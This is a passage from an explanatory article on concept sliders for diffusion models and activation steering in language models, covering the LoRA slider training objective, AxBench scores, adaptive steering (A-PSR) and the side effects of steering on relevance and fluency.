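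This recognition test matters because a generator trained with a classifier could learn to flip its label with patterns too subtle for people to notice. The test did not include retinas, where the flip rate was most impressive, although the leading attributes there matched known signs of disease. It also didn't measure whether people could predict the classifier's decisions after seeing the attributes. Like an edited column in the What-If Tool, a StylEx image can show that glasses raise the score for "old", but not whether people with glasses are older.

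### Sliders in a model's weights

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Changing the prompt from "person" to "old person" often changes the whole composition, and words give little control over how strong the change is. *Concept Sliders* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) builds sliders from small changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

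For a weight matrix $W_0$, the slider's setting $\alpha$ controls how much of a learned change to add:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA.$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, and using them this way is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If $W_0$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and $B$ and $A$ have a rank of 4, training the slider means learning 8,000 numbers instead of a million.

The slider's meaning comes from a pair of opposing prompts, such as "old person" and "young person". At each step $t$, the diffusion model predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in the current image $x$. Training adjusts the slider so that the modified model's prediction becomes

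$$\epsilon^*(x, c, t) = \epsilon(x, c, t) + \eta\,\big[\epsilon(x, c_{+}, t) - \epsilon(x, c_{-}, t)\big],$$

where $c$ is the neutral prompt "person", $c_{+}$ and $c_{-}$ are the opposing prompts, and $\eta$ sets the strength. To stop age from altering race, the researchers repeat the comparison with a list of races added to both prompts and sum the differences. For visual qualities that are hard to put into words, such as the shape of an eyebrow, pairs of before-and-after images can replace the prompts.

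The age slider changed a person's apparent race or gender in 36% of images without the lists of attributes to preserve, and in 10% with them. That is good enough for most artists, but an auditor who used the slider to test a classifier for age bias would still change apparent race or gender in one image out of ten. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the attributes to preserve, and they suggest automating the choice.

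They also made a slider for better hands, a well-known weakness of these generators at the time. Raters judged the hands distorted in 62% of 150 images made without the slider and in 22% of 150 images made with it from the same prompts and starting noise. In about 80% of pairs, most raters judged the image made with another slider, for general realism, to be the more realistic one. Scores on a standard automatic measure of image quality contradicted these ratings, improving when the slider moved towards distortion. These studies tested the images but didn't test whether people could use the sliders to reach a goal.

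Later work has reduced the training or data that such sliders need. *FreeSliders* (2025) needs no training for each concept and also works for audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) learns a direction for room lighting from very little data, and the sign of the setting determines whether the lights turn on or off.

### Steering a language model

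Researchers can also add a concept vector to the activations of a language model while it writes. This is called activation steering. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At one layer, the usual method changes the activations $a_i$ for every token $i$ by the same amount:

$$a_i' = a_i + \alpha v.$$

Unlike TCAV's infinitesimal step, this one can have any length, and people can read the result.

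Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how reliably this works for 500 concepts at each of two layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, a larger language model wrote 72 example texts that contained it, and 72 ordinary texts served as the negative set. The steered model then answered everyday instructions. Another language model acted as judge and gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

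$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or zero if any of them is zero. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points gets 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer without the concept gets nothing.

The method closest to an ordinary CAV, a linear classifier trained on the activations, was among the best at detecting concepts. It scored a text with the concept above a text without it about 94% of the time. Used as a steering vector, the same direction scored an average of 0.098. An answer that avoids a zero in all three respects gets at least 1 point overall, so at most 10% of the answers managed this. The difference of means detected concepts equally well and scored 0.239 for steering, which fits the advice from Pahde and colleagues to prefer it for changing a network's response. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns its vector by training the steered model to produce the example texts, scored 0.543.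 Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at 0.894.

The names may partly explain the poor results. They came from automatic descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders, which *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises as often too fine-grained and not organised by subject or level of detail. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead named such features by matching them to the tags people had given to posts on the question-and-answer websites of Stack Exchange. With names like "baseball", and a strength chosen separately for each feature, steering with several sets of tags did about as well as fine-tuning the model with LoRA. Prompting also improved and still performed better.

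Another weakness is that the usual method pushes equally hard on every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without an instruction in the prompt, and found that the instruction changed them strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They therefore let the strength depend on the activations:

$$a_i' = a_i + \alpha\,\lambda(a_i)\,v, \qquad \lambda(a_i) = \max(0,\; w \cdot a_i + b).$$

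Training fits $v$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations approximate the prompted ones. Applied at every layer, this method, called A-PSR, scored higher than prompting on AxBench, with 0.871 against 0.731 for the smaller model and 1.120 against 1.075 for the larger one. It scored higher because the answers expressed the concept more strongly. In the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

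### What steering costs

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods and measured their side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, refusal of harmful requests and other abilities. When they averaged the side effects with equal weights, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. The table below shows some of their results for the smaller Gemma model, as changes on the judge's scale from 0 to 2. In each cell, the first number is for English instructions and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

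| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

In English, the difference-of-means vector reduced fluency almost as much as it strengthened the concept. In the other languages, it strengthened the concept just as much, but fluency fell by more than twice as much as in English. Someone who checked only whether the concept appeared would think the vector worked equally well in every language.

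A-PSR's results show how it can win on AxBench and still not beat prompting here. If an answer's concept score rises from 0 to 1 while its relevance score falls from 2 to 1 and its third score stays at 2, the harmonic mean rises from 0 to 1.2. Which method is better depends on how much a user minds less relevant answers. Yang and colleagues note that steering still has an advantage as a slider, because its strength is adjustable and can go beyond what a prompt achieves. In Wu and colleagues' tests, however, a larger step always made the answers less relevant.

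The measured losses are uncertain. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a rank correlation between human ratings and a similar judge's scores of 0.55 for the presence of a concept, but only 0.19 for fluency. The agreement on fluency is probably weak partly because many answers were near the top of the scale, which leaves little to rank. Gemma 2 is also small and old by late-2026 standards, and these tests don't establish how larger models respond.

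Averages also hide large differences between concepts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering success varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. It proposes that a vector will steer more reliably if the activations of its positive and negative examples are well separated. Good separation is not enough, since the linear classifier in AxBench separated the examples well but steered badly. Separation could still help predict which concepts will work with a given method.

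Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can test whether a direction's name fits. If pushing along a direction called "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the direction does more than pick out posts that happened to carry the tag. An analyst should still check the answers for other changes, because a direction that also brings in other sports would pass the same test.
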